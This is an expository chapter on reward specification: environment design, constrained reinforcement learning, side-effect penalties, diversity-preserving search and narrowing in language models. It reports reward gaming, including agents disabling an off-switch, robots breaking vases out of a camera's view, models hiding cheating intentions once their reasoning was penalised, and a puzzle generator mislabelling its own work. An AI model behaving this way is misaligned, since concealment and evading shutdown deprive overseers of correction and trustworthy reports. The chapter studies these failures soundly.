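Simple rewards can produce complex behaviour in a rich environment, but somebody has to design that environment. In hide-and-seek, the basic reward was 1 or −1, but the environment needed much more careful design. Fewer phases of strategy emerged when Baker and colleagues randomised the environment less. They also found that changing the minimum number of long boxes, or letting individual players rather than teams control the locks, could greatly increase the training required.

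Automatic generation reduces this work but does not eliminate it. A developer using PAIRED still decides what the generator can vary, and a generator that can only place walls will never produce a staircase. Liu and David's method requires an expert to supply the hardest map, the permitted mutations, the constraints on valid maps and the measure of difficulty, whereas the entire reward for their fire engine is five numbers.

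Specifying an environment can still be easier than specifying behaviour. Heess and colleagues had to know what hurdles look like, but not how each of three bodies should move its joints to get over one. A homeowner can describe the stairs and doors in a house without knowing how a robot should climb or open them. This advantage is greatest when the behaviour people want also helps the robot earn its reward, as jumping does on a course with hurdles.

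Slowing down near a vase is different, because it takes time and adds nothing to the robot's score. The designer of a simulated house could make broken glass jam the robot's wheels for two minutes. If the robot normally delivers one object every two minutes, breaking a vase means one fewer delivery, the same as a penalty of 1 in the score. The robot will go around the vase if the detour takes less than two minutes, but will drive through it if the detour takes longer. The designer still has to think of the vase and decide how much it is worth.

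Another drawback of using physics for this purpose is that broken glass might not stop the robot in a real house. If the robot keeps learning there, it can discover that breaking a vase no longer delays it, and it then has no incentive to avoid breaking the next one. A penalty in the score would still apply there, as long as the grader could detect the damage.

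## Penalising undesired outcomes

A penalty in the score is one way to protect a vase. The designer can also make the breakage impossible, end the trial when it happens, or limit how often it may happen. Each device requires different information:

| Device | For the vase | What the designer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Make it impossible | Lock the vase in a cupboard | A barrier that leaves the task possible |
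| End the trial | Stop as soon as a vase breaks | A detector, and enough reward still to come |
| Subtract a penalty | Take off 5 points per vase | A detector and a price |
| Set a limit | Allow one broken vase per 100 trips | A detector and an acceptable frequency |

### Making the outcome impossible

Locking a vase in a cupboard keeps it safe whatever the score rewards, and nobody has to decide what the vase is worth. But a barrier can block the task. If the only hall to the nest leads past the vase, locking that hall protects the vase but stops the tidying. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) studies a supervisor that keeps a learner's behaviour within a written specification, and gives the exact condition under which the learner can still reach its best policy.

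Barriers in a simulator can fail if its physics is flawed. In hide-and-seek, hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them through a corner of the surrounding wall.

Developers can withhold permissions from language-model agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes Progent, a guard that gives each tool call only the privileges it needs, and POLAR, which blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, also lets a provider label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the label is advisory and prevents nothing unless another program enforces it. Permissions are also coarse, since an agent allowed to forward email can usually forward the wrong message.

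### Ending the trial

Simulated walking tasks often end a trial when the robot's torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. If a humanoid walks well for ten seconds, then falls and thrashes on the ground until the trial ends, the wasted energy lowers its total reward, and the learning algorithm undervalues the ten seconds of good walking. Ending the trial at the fall keeps the thrashing from affecting the total.

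According to Dharna and colleagues, Batra and colleagues removed this cut-off in 2024. They were looking for a wide variety of gaits, which they sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They had assumed that a robot could not move forward with almost no foot contact. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground.

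The reward for moving forward did not require walking. The height rule had prevented this way of moving, so anyone who copied the reward without the rule would have set a different task. But the rule had also kept researchers who wanted variety from finding a method that worked.

When a trial ends early, the agent loses whatever reward it would have earned in the rest of it. That loss may be large early in a good trial, but it is almost nothing near the end. If the remaining reward would be negative, the agent gains by ending the trial. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per minute, and the trial ends when it delivers the last object, which earns 10 points. If the delivery would take 15 minutes, carrying on would earn −5 points, while breaking a vase would end the trial at once and earn 0. The smaller models that Çağatan and Zhao trained on Island Navigation learned to walk into the water for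 much the same reason.

Replacing the time penalty with a bonus for every minute without a breakage removes this incentive but creates another. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that earns bonuses may put off finishing to collect more of them.

### Choosing a penalty

Suppose the robot loses 4 points for the time it takes to drive around the vase and 5 points for breaking it. The robot takes the detour. In a larger house, the detour loses it 12 points, so the same robot drives through the vase and incurs the 5-point penalty.

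If the owner thinks a vase is worth only 5 points of tidying, the robot made the right choice in both houses. But the designer may have chosen 5 simply because it worked in the first house, where a penalty of 500 would have led to the same route.

Using a penalty of 500 everywhere causes a different problem. Suppose every trip past the vase carries a 3% risk of breaking it, however carefully the robot drives. The expected penalty is then 15 points per trip. If each object is worth 10 points, the robot will leave everything beyond the vase where it is.

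Several penalties are much harder to balance than one. Roy and colleagues trained a simulated game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden ground 99% of the time, and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each penalty, from a tenth of the scale of the main reward to ten times that scale:

| Requirements | Combinations tried | Result |
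|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also navigated well |
| Marker and ground | 49 | 2 met both requirements and navigated well |
| Marker, ground and energy | 343 | None met all three and navigated well |

Seven values make a coarse grid, and Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a better search could help. Suitable weights may still exist, but the failures show that trial and error is an unreliable way to find them.

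### Setting a limit

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer state the acceptable frequency and leaves the weight to the algorithm:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R(π) is the expected total reward of the policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit on that cost. If each broken vase has a cost of 1, then d is the highest average number of breakages the designer will accept. This form can express the earlier goal of as many toys as possible with at most half a breakage a week, which no single total reward could.

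A common solution method combines the reward and the limit, using an adjustable penalty weight λ, called a multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The learner adjusts its policy to increase L. After each round of practice, a second rule adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

The multiplier rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy stays below it. The step size η sets how fast the multiplier changes.

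Suppose the limit is one broken vase per 100 trips, so d = 0.01 per trip. Let η be 1, start λ at 0, and update it after every trip. Suppose also that the robot always takes the best route for the current λ. At first it breaks a vase on every trip, so λ rises by 0.99 per trip. In the small house, λ passes 4 after five trips and the robot switches to the detour. In the larger house, λ passes 12 after 13 trips. The designer set the same limit for both houses, and the update rule produced a suitable penalty in each.

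After that, λ falls by 0.01 on every safe trip until it drops below the reward lost by taking the detour and the robot breaks another vase, which happens about once in 100 trips. The robot has no reason to do better than the limit, so an owner who wants no breakages should not set it at 1%. Training should also take place in a simulator, because the robot breaks vases early on. If the designer fixes λ after training in the small house, it becomes an ordinary penalty of between 4 and 5, which would be too low for the larger house.

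Roy and colleagues defined each limit as a share of time, such as at most 1% of the time on forbidden ground. Their learner could solve the navigation task when it had to meet any one of five limits. When it had to meet all five, it kept within them but did not reach the goal.

They fixed this by also requiring the agent to reach the goal in 99% of trials. While the agent fell short of that, the algorithm also gave more weight to the main reward, which included small rewards for progress. The agent then met all five limits and reached the goal. In a larger game world, it met four limits after up to 50 million training steps.

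When the researchers set a limit that the agent could not meet, requiring a character never to touch the ground, the multiplier grew without bound and training collapsed. They prevented this by rescaling the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main reward always added up to 1.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds constraints to GRPO, the language-model training algorithm described earlier, but as in every version of this approach, someone still has to specify which outcomes to limit.

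### Penalties for outcomes nobody listed

By Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, a strong optimiser can drive whatever the designer left off the list down to its minimum. Researchers have therefore looked for a general penalty for changing the world, one that covers the vase without mentioning vases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the robot's total reward at each step as

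r − β d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the present situation and s′ is the baseline it is compared with. The function d measures how much s differs from s′, and β sets the size of the penalty. The task reward must still be able to outweigh the penalty, because some tasks require changing the situation, as when a robot has to break eggs to make an omelette.

One simple measure is whether the robot can get back to the baseline. But once the robot has broken one vase, it can never get back, so breaking a hundred more costs nothing extra. Relative reachability instead counts how many possible situations the robot has put out of reach:

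d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all |S| possible situations x. R(s; x) measures how easily the robot can get from s to x, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (already there). In the simplest version, R is 1 whenever the robot can get to x at all.

Suppose a house contains two vases and nothing else can change. There are four situations: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. The robot can reach all four from the first. After it breaks one vase, it can reach two, so the penalty is 0.5. After it breaks both, it can reach only one, so the penalty is 0.75.

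The second vase therefore adds to the penalty, but less than the first did. Breaking k vases gives a penalty of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. The penalty for ten is 0.999, so breaking an eleventh adds almost nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the situations that people care about, which would help but would bring back some of the work of listing those situations.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related measure called attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies n auxiliary rewards, which stand for other goals that the agent might have had. The agent loses reward for changing its ability to achieve them:

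R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R(s, a) is the task reward, and λ now scales the side-effect penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could still get from auxiliary reward i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose one auxiliary reward requires an intact vase and another requires an open door. Breaking the vase lowers the first's attainable return from 10 to 0 and leaves the second's at 8. With λ = 1, the penalty is (10 + 0)/2 = 5.

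The auxiliary rewards do not have to describe anything people want. In one small puzzle, five random auxiliary rewards were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner. Turner and colleagues think this works because actions that ruin one goal tend to ruin many others.

### Choosing the baseline

Using the starting situation as the baseline, though it is the obvious choice, gives the agent an incentive to stop other people from changing anything. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in a tiny simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal equally quickly whether or not it touched the dish. With this baseline, both the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties led it to take the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be irreversible.

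Another baseline is what the world would be like now if the robot had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can encourage the robot to undo its own useful work. In a second puzzle, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that was carrying it to destruction. The vase is broken in the world without the robot, so keeping it intact counts as a deviation from the baseline at every later step, and agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

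The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. An agent that rescues a vase is penalised once, when it moves the vase, and gains nothing by reversing the rescue. This comparison can miss delayed effects, such as a vase breaking two steps after the agent puts it on a belt, so the program has to predict what would follow from both the action and doing nothing.

However, doing nothing can sometimes cause harm. A car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so a penalty measured against doing nothing would not penalise a driving agent for spilling the coffee itself. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a baseline in which the car keeps following the road, but note that such a baseline is hard to define for every task.

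The designer must also decide whether to penalise only lost abilities or gained ones too. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, an agent that disables its off-switch gains abilities, so a penalty for losses alone does not discourage it. Relative reachability failed such a test in experiments by Turner and colleagues. Attainable utility preservation passed when it could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model, but a version without a model disabled the switch. However, penalising gains may also discourage useful changes.

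With the stepwise baseline, both measures avoided the sushi, vase and crate failures in Krakovna and colleagues' small puzzles. But for each puzzle, the researchers chose the β that gave the best hidden score, which already included the side effects. The designer of a house robot has no such score for side effects that nobody thought to list.

### SafeLife

SafeLife is a larger test built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours. An agent moves through the grid and earns reward for creating grey cells or removing red ones. The reward does not depend on the green patterns, which are easily disturbed. The evaluators compare the final positions of the green cells with where they would have been without the agent. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the test, called for more research before anyone applied either side-effect measure to such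 large, changing worlds.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried attainable utility preservation there with a single auxiliary reward. They let an agent explore at random, trained a neural network to compress what it saw into one number, and used that number as the reward. These were the results compared with the same learner without a side-effect penalty:

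| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The higher rewards are surprising, since a penalty should not improve the best possible score. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide learning, as a shaping reward would.

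They also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting colour. On two of the tasks where little changed by itself, the agent with this penalty caused fewer side effects than one using their method, but earned less reward. Where yellow cells kept appearing, it wandered about and usually earned nothing.

These results come from the levels the agents trained on, eight for each set of runs. Side effects tended to increase with more levels, though the method still beat the ordinary learner. Using more auxiliary rewards did not reliably help, and using four or eight gave unexpectedly poor results.

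When the researchers raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving altogether. The 2019 version shows how this can happen. Reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the trial, after which the agent could achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The formula set the penalty for losing all of them at λ, so finishing was worth 1 − λ. At λ = 1.2, the agent would lose 0.2 points by finishing and none by doing nothing.

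Both measures also penalise only changes in what the robot can still do, so even with a better baseline they would put little or no penalty on undesired actions that barely affect its options. Waking a baby closes off few future possibilities and reading somebody's letters closes off none, but the people in the house would object to both.

### Side effects of language-model agents

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models for side effects on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the benchmark lists the changes the user has authorised and counts any other change, apart from minor bookkeeping, as a side effect. For example, a model that replies to a customer about an outage should not also comment on the internal ticket.

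Models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. Ambiguous requests raise both figures. If a user asks the model to send "Alice's Q3 Plan email" to a colleague and two emails match, the model should ask which one. Models acted without asking in 38.8% of such runs. The benchmark counts the goal as achieved by default in these tasks, so the rate among successful runs is more informative for clear requests, where it was 4.1%.

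A grader that checked only the goal would score DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 about the same, since both achieved it in about 88% of runs. But DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Newer models may do better. The benchmark records whether the user authorised a change, not how much harm it did, so a stray internal comment counts as much as an email to the wrong customer.

Çağatan and Zhao's 2026 experiments included a puzzle much like the one with the crate. All four models they tested without further training had hidden scores 6 to 10 points below their observed scores. The hidden score accounts for irreversible box moves, so the models were probably leaving boxes where they could not recover them. But the prompts stated no objective, so the models had not been told to keep the boxes movable.

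A list of permitted changes suits a request to forward one email, because almost every other change is off limits. To write such a list for tidying a house, the owner would have to decide in advance which of thousands of small changes to allow.

### Violations that nobody detects

Penalties, limits and rules for ending a trial all depend on detecting the violation. Suppose each detected breakage costs 20 points and the detour costs 4. A camera catches 90% of breakages when the hall light is on and 10% when it is off:

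| Behaviour | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Take the detour | 4 |
| Drive through the vase with the light on | 18 |
| Switch off the light and drive through the vase | 2 |

Training favours a robot that breaks the vase out of the camera's view. The robot does not need to know that anyone is watching. In an evolutionary algorithm, controllers whose breakages the camera misses keep their high scores, so the algorithm copies them. The self-copying programs that paused during a test evolved in this way.

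A heavier penalty can help. At 50 points, driving through the vase in the dark carries an expected penalty of 5, so the detour is better. But if the camera records only 1% of breakages in the dark, the penalty has to exceed 400, and if it records none, no penalty is large enough. A limit has the same weakness, because the multiplier responds only to the breakages the camera records.

OpenAI reported in March 2025 that penalising a model for reasoning text that revealed an intention to cheat could teach it to hide the intention and go on cheating.

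The designer can keep a second detector out of training. If the owner counts the vases by hand each week and never adds the result to the score, the count can show whether the robot breaks fewer vases or only fewer in view of the camera. The count becomes less independent if the designer keeps retraining the robot until the count looks good, because the designer is then selecting for whatever the count misses. Locking the vases in a cupboard avoids this problem if the robot cannot open it.

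## Preserving diversity

A designer who selects robots by a single score usually ends up with many copies of one kind of robot, so a flaw in the score affects all of them. Keeping several kinds gives the designer alternatives and can also help a search find solutions that the score would steer it away from.

### How selection removes variety

If an algorithm evolves 100 foraging controllers by replacing the lower-scoring half with copies of the upper half in each generation, a controller that scores higher than the rest can fill the population in seven generations. As long as its copies keep the advantage, there are 2 of them after one generation, 4 after two and 64 after six. Gentler selection only delays this. If controllers reproduce in proportion to their scores and the best one scores 10% more than the others, its descendants make up half the population after about 48 generations and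 99% after about 96. Mutation keeps adding small differences, but the controllers are still variations on one design.

The winning controller may have earned its score by taking a peg out of the nest and putting it back. The designer can quickly correct the scoring rule, but by then the population may no longer contain a controller that forages properly.

Variety also protects against failures that nobody has noticed yet. If a design has a 20% chance of failing in a house with a steep staircase, ten copies of it will all fail in 20% of such houses. Ten different designs, each with the same 20% chance but failing independently, would all fail in about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰). Designs that evolved under the same score are unlikely to fail independently, so the real benefit is smaller.

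### Deceptive scores

In the earlier example, a robot had to reach a nest behind a wall, and the only door was at the far end of the room. A robot pressed against the wall may be one metre from the nest in a straight line, while a robot halfway to the door may be five metres away but much closer to a solution. Selecting controllers by distance keeps the one that stops at the wall and discards the one that heads for the door.

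In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call such intermediate behaviours stepping stones and compare the problem to a Chinese finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart is the obvious way to free them, but it fails because they first have to move closer together. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm guided by the score does not reach the objective in a reasonable time. By this definition, a designer may not know that a problem is deceptive until a search has failed.

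Researchers disagree about how common deception is. Lehman and Stanley cite some who think its importance is exaggerated and another who concluded that every challenging problem contains some deception. They think more ambitious goals are more likely to involve it, because it is harder to know in advance which stepping stones lead to those goals.

### Searching for novelty

Their remedy, novelty search, drops the objective. It rewards a candidate for behaving differently from the candidates before it:

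novelty(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the candidate's behaviour, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours in the present population and an archive of earlier ones. The designer chooses a behaviour descriptor, the features that count as behaviour. For a robot in a maze, the descriptor was its final position, and dist was the squared distance between two final positions. With k = 2, a robot that stops 1 and 2 metres from the two nearest final positions has a novelty of (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, while one that stops 3 and 5 metres away has a novelty of 17. As more robots finish in a dead end, the novelty of finishing there falls.

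The test used a simulated robot with six distance sensors and a rough compass pointing towards the goal. Neural networks controlled the robot, and the NEAT algorithm evolved the networks, starting with simple ones and adding connections. Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of choosing parents: by novelty, by how close the robot finished to the goal, and at random. The hard maze had dead ends near the goal, so to solve it robots had to pass through places with much lower fitness.

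| Maze | Novelty | Fitness | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not reported |

In the hard maze, selecting parents by fitness worked no better than selecting them at random. In the medium maze, fitness always succeeded eventually, but it needed about 56,000 evaluations on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty.

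A search guided by a better score would also have solved the hard maze. One such score is the length of the shortest open path to the goal, which falls steadily along the right route. But calculating it requires a map of the maze, which novelty search doesn't need.

The designer still draws on knowledge of the task when choosing the descriptor. Finishing position suits a task whose goal is to reach a place, and a descriptor such as the number of turns would probably have been much less useful. But the descriptor can be quite crude. When the researchers divided the maze into a four-by-four grid and treated all robots that finished in the same square as alike, the search took about three times as long but still did far better than a search guided by fitness.

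The last row of the table shows a case where novelty alone works poorly. With two walls missing, a robot could drive out into empty space, where a slightly different heading always led to a new finishing place, so it could keep being novel without learning anything about the maze. Novelty succeeded five times and fitness twice, which is not a significant difference, so neither method is reliable in a large open space.

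A long description of behaviour did not cause the same trouble. The researchers recorded the robot's position 200 times per trial, which gave 400 numbers instead of two, and novelty search in the enclosed maze did about as well as before. They suggest that NEAT helped by trying simple behaviours before complicated ones. The trouble seems to depend on whether new behaviour is easy to produce without any useful skill. In a house it often is, since there are thousands of ways to scatter laundry.

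### Fitness sharing

Other methods keep the score and limit how far one kind of solution can spread. Fitness sharing, which David Goldberg and Jon Richardson introduced in 1987, makes similar candidates divide their fitness among themselves:

f′ᵢ = fᵢ / Σⱼ sh(dᵢⱼ)

The distance dᵢⱼ measures how different candidates i and j are. The function sh is 1 for identical candidates and usually falls linearly to 0 at distance σ. Candidates farther apart than σ do not compete. The sum includes the candidate itself, so it is never less than 1.

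For example, a population of ten might contain eight identical controllers that finish at the wall with a fitness of 9, and two others, identical to each other, that head for the door with a fitness of 5. If the two groups are further apart than σ, each controller at the wall has a shared fitness of 9/8, or about 1.1, and each of the others has 5/2 = 2.5, so the smaller group reproduces faster. The two groups have equal shared fitness when about six controllers finish at the wall and four head for the door.

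The designer has to choose σ and decide what counts as a difference. If the distance compares the numbers in the controllers' neural networks, it may be large for two controllers that behave identically. Lehman and Stanley warn that a deceptive score can then still misdirect the search. Sharing does not solve the bootstrap problem either, because a controller with zero pegs still has a fitness of zero however unusual it is.

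### A grid of different solutions

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015, combines a score with a behaviour descriptor. It divides the possible descriptors into a grid and keeps the best candidate found for each cell:

1. Test some random candidates and put each one in the cell that matches its behaviour.
2. Choose an occupied cell at random, copy the candidate in it and mutate the copy.
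3. Test the copy, measuring both its score and its descriptor.
4. Put it in its cell if the cell is empty or the occupant has a lower score. Otherwise discard it.
5. Go back to step 2.

For the house robot, the descriptor could be its top speed and how close it comes to furniture. With five levels for each, the grid has 25 cells. A fast robot that brushes past the vase may bring in ten objects, and a slow one that keeps its distance may bring in seven. They occupy different cells, so neither replaces the other. The owner can then pick the slow one.

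*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully et al., 2015) used such a grid to help a six-legged robot cope with damage. The score was walking speed, and the descriptor was the proportion of time each leg touched the ground. With five levels for each of six legs, the grid had 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, and a search in simulation filled about 13,000 of them.

When the real robot lost a leg or suffered other damage, it tried the gait with the highest predicted speed in the grid. If it moved more slowly than predicted, the program lowered its estimates for similar gaits and chose another. The robot usually found a gait that worked within two minutes. A gait that hardly used the missing leg may have been mediocre while the robot was intact, so a search for speed alone would have discarded it. The grid still contained it because no faster gait used the legs in the same way.

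The same search had to fill the cells for robots whose feet never touched the ground. Dharna and colleagues note that it did so by flipping the robot upside down.

MAP-Elites preserves only the differences that its descriptor measures. If noise is missing from both the descriptor and the score, a noisy robot that fetches eight objects will replace a quiet one in the same cell that fetches seven. The house's original problem then recurs within each cell. Including noise level in the descriptor would keep the quiet robot, but every extra feature with five levels makes the grid five times larger. Ten such features give almost ten million cells, and the search has to divide its tests among them.

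### Selecting on one test at a time

Designers normally add up a candidate's results across tests, but lexicase selection, which Lee Spector introduced in 2012 for evolving programs, compares candidates on one test at a time. Each time it chooses a parent, it shuffles the tests and keeps only the candidates with the best result on the first one. If several are tied, it compares them on the next test, and so on until one is left or the tests run out. If several still remain, it picks one of them at random.

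Three candidates show the difference:

| Candidate | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Sum | Chance under lexicase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Specialist A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| Specialist B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 50% |

Selecting the highest total score always picks the generalist. Lexicase leaves only specialist A if test 1 or 2 comes first, and only specialist B if test 3 or 4 does. The generalist never becomes a parent because on every test one of the specialists scores higher.

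The specialists may be better parents because each fully solves half the tests and crossover might combine their solutions, whereas the generalist fully solves none. But someone who had to use one of the three right away might well prefer the generalist. Lexicase only chooses parents, so the designer still needs another rule for choosing the finished product.

Lexicase selection also gives a faulty test more influence. Suppose a fourth candidate exploits a loophole in an extra test, scoring 1 there and 0 on everything else, while no other candidate scores above 0.6 on that test. Its total of 1 would never win if selection used summed scores, but under lexicase it becomes a parent whenever the faulty test comes first, which happens one time in five.

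### Specifying what counts as different

The programmer Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, a game in which a player can play for hours before winning anything. To encourage exploration, he rewarded the agent for seeing new screens. The program stored shrunken copies of past screens and counted the current one as new if it was not close to any of them. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent quickly left its starting room but then stopped in the first town, at a spot with moving water, flowers and people walking.

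The moving parts kept producing screens that the program had not stored. If three animations have four frames each and a passer-by can stand in 20 places, one spot has 4³ × 20 = 1,280 possible screens, and the agent can collect them all by standing still. Whidden raised how much a screen had to differ from the stored ones to count as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. The right threshold depends on the game, since one that is too high would also treat two similar rooms as the same place.

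A language model can get round a descriptor by misdescribing its work. Pourcel, Colas and colleagues (2023), in *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models*, built ACES, a system that uses a grid like that of MAP-Elites to collect programming puzzles. One model writes puzzles, another labels each with the skills needed to solve it, chosen from a list of 20, and each combination of skills has its own cell. A puzzle's score is its difficulty for a third model:

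difficulty = 100 × (1 − share of 50 attempts that succeed)

A puzzle that the model solves five times out of 50 scores 90. ACES discards puzzles that the model never solves, since they may have no solution.

In early experiments, the generator wrote simple, generic puzzles and listed the requested skills in the description, although solving the puzzles did not require them. The labeller accepted the descriptions and filed the puzzles under rare combinations of skills. ACES then used these puzzles as examples for new ones, so the false descriptions spread. Dharna and colleagues report that most of the archive filled up this way and appeared to hold a great variety of sophisticated problems. The researchers fixed this by having a model describe each finished puzzle without seeing the requested skills.

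Pourcel and colleagues point out that the difficulty score can also be exploited, though they did not see the generator do this. A puzzle that randomly accepted any answer one time in 50 would have a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. With exactly one success, it would score 98, although there was nothing to solve. They also measured diversity in ways that the search did not use, much as the owner's weekly vase count is not used to train the robot.

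Keeping candidates diverse does not help if the same faulty judge scores all of them. Rainbow Teaming, another system that Dharna and colleagues describe, used MAP-Elites to collect different prompts that make a language model respond unsafely. A second model, the judge, scored each prompt by estimating the probability that the response was unsafe. The search found prompts so strange that the judge rated harmless responses as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that did not work. The judge was more resistant to this error when it compared responses instead of scoring them one by one.

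### Loss of variety in language models

Reinforcement learning can reduce the diversity of a language model's output, just as selection reduces the diversity of a population. Dharna and colleagues recount an extreme case in which an OpenAI team trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for cheerful text, and every story the team tried ended up at a wedding party. Once, the model broke off a story and began an unrelated one about a wedding. Paul Christiano, who worked on the project, suggested that the reward model was more confident about weddings than about other happy events.

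Even a tiny advantage is enough for this. If a wedding scores 0.95 and every other happy ending 0.90, the policy with the highest average score writes nothing but weddings. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a common form of this penalty, the best policy gives each text y the probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is its probability under the original model, r(y) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If 1% of the original stories ended in weddings, the share rises to 1.6% at β = 0.1 and to 60% at β = 0.01. The penalty therefore preserves variety, but it holds back improvements in the same way.

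On tasks with a right answer, the usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Two problems show how training can raise it for one attempt and lower it for many:

| Model | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given many attempts, often hundreds. The researchers concluded that this training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and reduces the number of solutions it can produce.

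One objection is that a model given hundreds of attempts at a problem whose answer is a small whole number may reach that answer through faulty reasoning. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if the reasoning was also correct, and found that trained models then kept an advantage. They relied on another language model to check the reasoning, and that model makes errors of its own. Another objection is that the training was too short. In a 2025 project called ProRL, Nvidia researchers trained a model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems that the original model failed to solve in every attempt.

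These results can all be right, because they come from different models, tasks and amounts of training. They suggest that narrowing is a common but avoidable result of rewarding correct answers. Narrowing matters less to someone who asks a question once than to a research team that samples a thousand answers and tests them all.

Narrowing looks different in tasks without a right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. Individual models repeated themselves, and models from different developers also gave strikingly similar answers. This does not show that reinforcement learning is the cause, since the models also learn from much of the same text and sometimes from one another's output. A user who asks several models may therefore get fewer independent opinions than it seems.

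### Rewarding variety and storing it

Some developers reward variety directly. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), Li and colleagues trained a classifier to judge whether two answers have essentially the same meaning, and multiplied each answer's quality score by a measure of how distinct it was. They reported gains in both quality and variety.

A simplified version, which works like fitness sharing, shows the effect on GRPO. Suppose all four attempts at a problem are correct, three by one method and one by another. With a reward of 1 each, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. If attempts that use the same method share the reward, the first three get 1/3 each and the fourth gets 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.29, so the fourth attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Training then favours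 the rarer method, but it also discourages three correct answers. As in ACES, a model could also learn to make one method look like two.

Variety can also be stored outside the model. AlphaEvolve, the DeepMind system whose polygon exploited a checker's tolerance, keeps a database of earlier programs, with a design that draws on MAP-Elites and on separately evolving populations. It puts some of these programs into the prompt for each new attempt, so a model that would repeat itself if given the same prompt gets a different one each time. ACES uses the same principle. With its labels corrected, it produced more varied and more difficult puzzles than standard methods that prompt a model with examples. However, an archive does not protect against a bad checker, because it stores exploits that pass the check along with valid solutions.

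### Is a search without a fixed goal safe?

An open-ended search keeps producing new kinds of things without a final goal. Some researchers hope that such searches will invent learning algorithms or make scientific discoveries. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) argues that they may be harder to control than ordinary optimisation because the designer's influence is indirect. The designer sets up conditions and incentives, much as a regulator does for an economy, and hopes that something useful will emerge.

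Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish between what the designer wants, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. Biological evolution rewards survival and reproduction, yet people use birth control. They think much of what people value comes from not devoting themselves to reproduction, so they do not regard this gap as simply a failure. But it is a problem for a designer who wants predictable agents.

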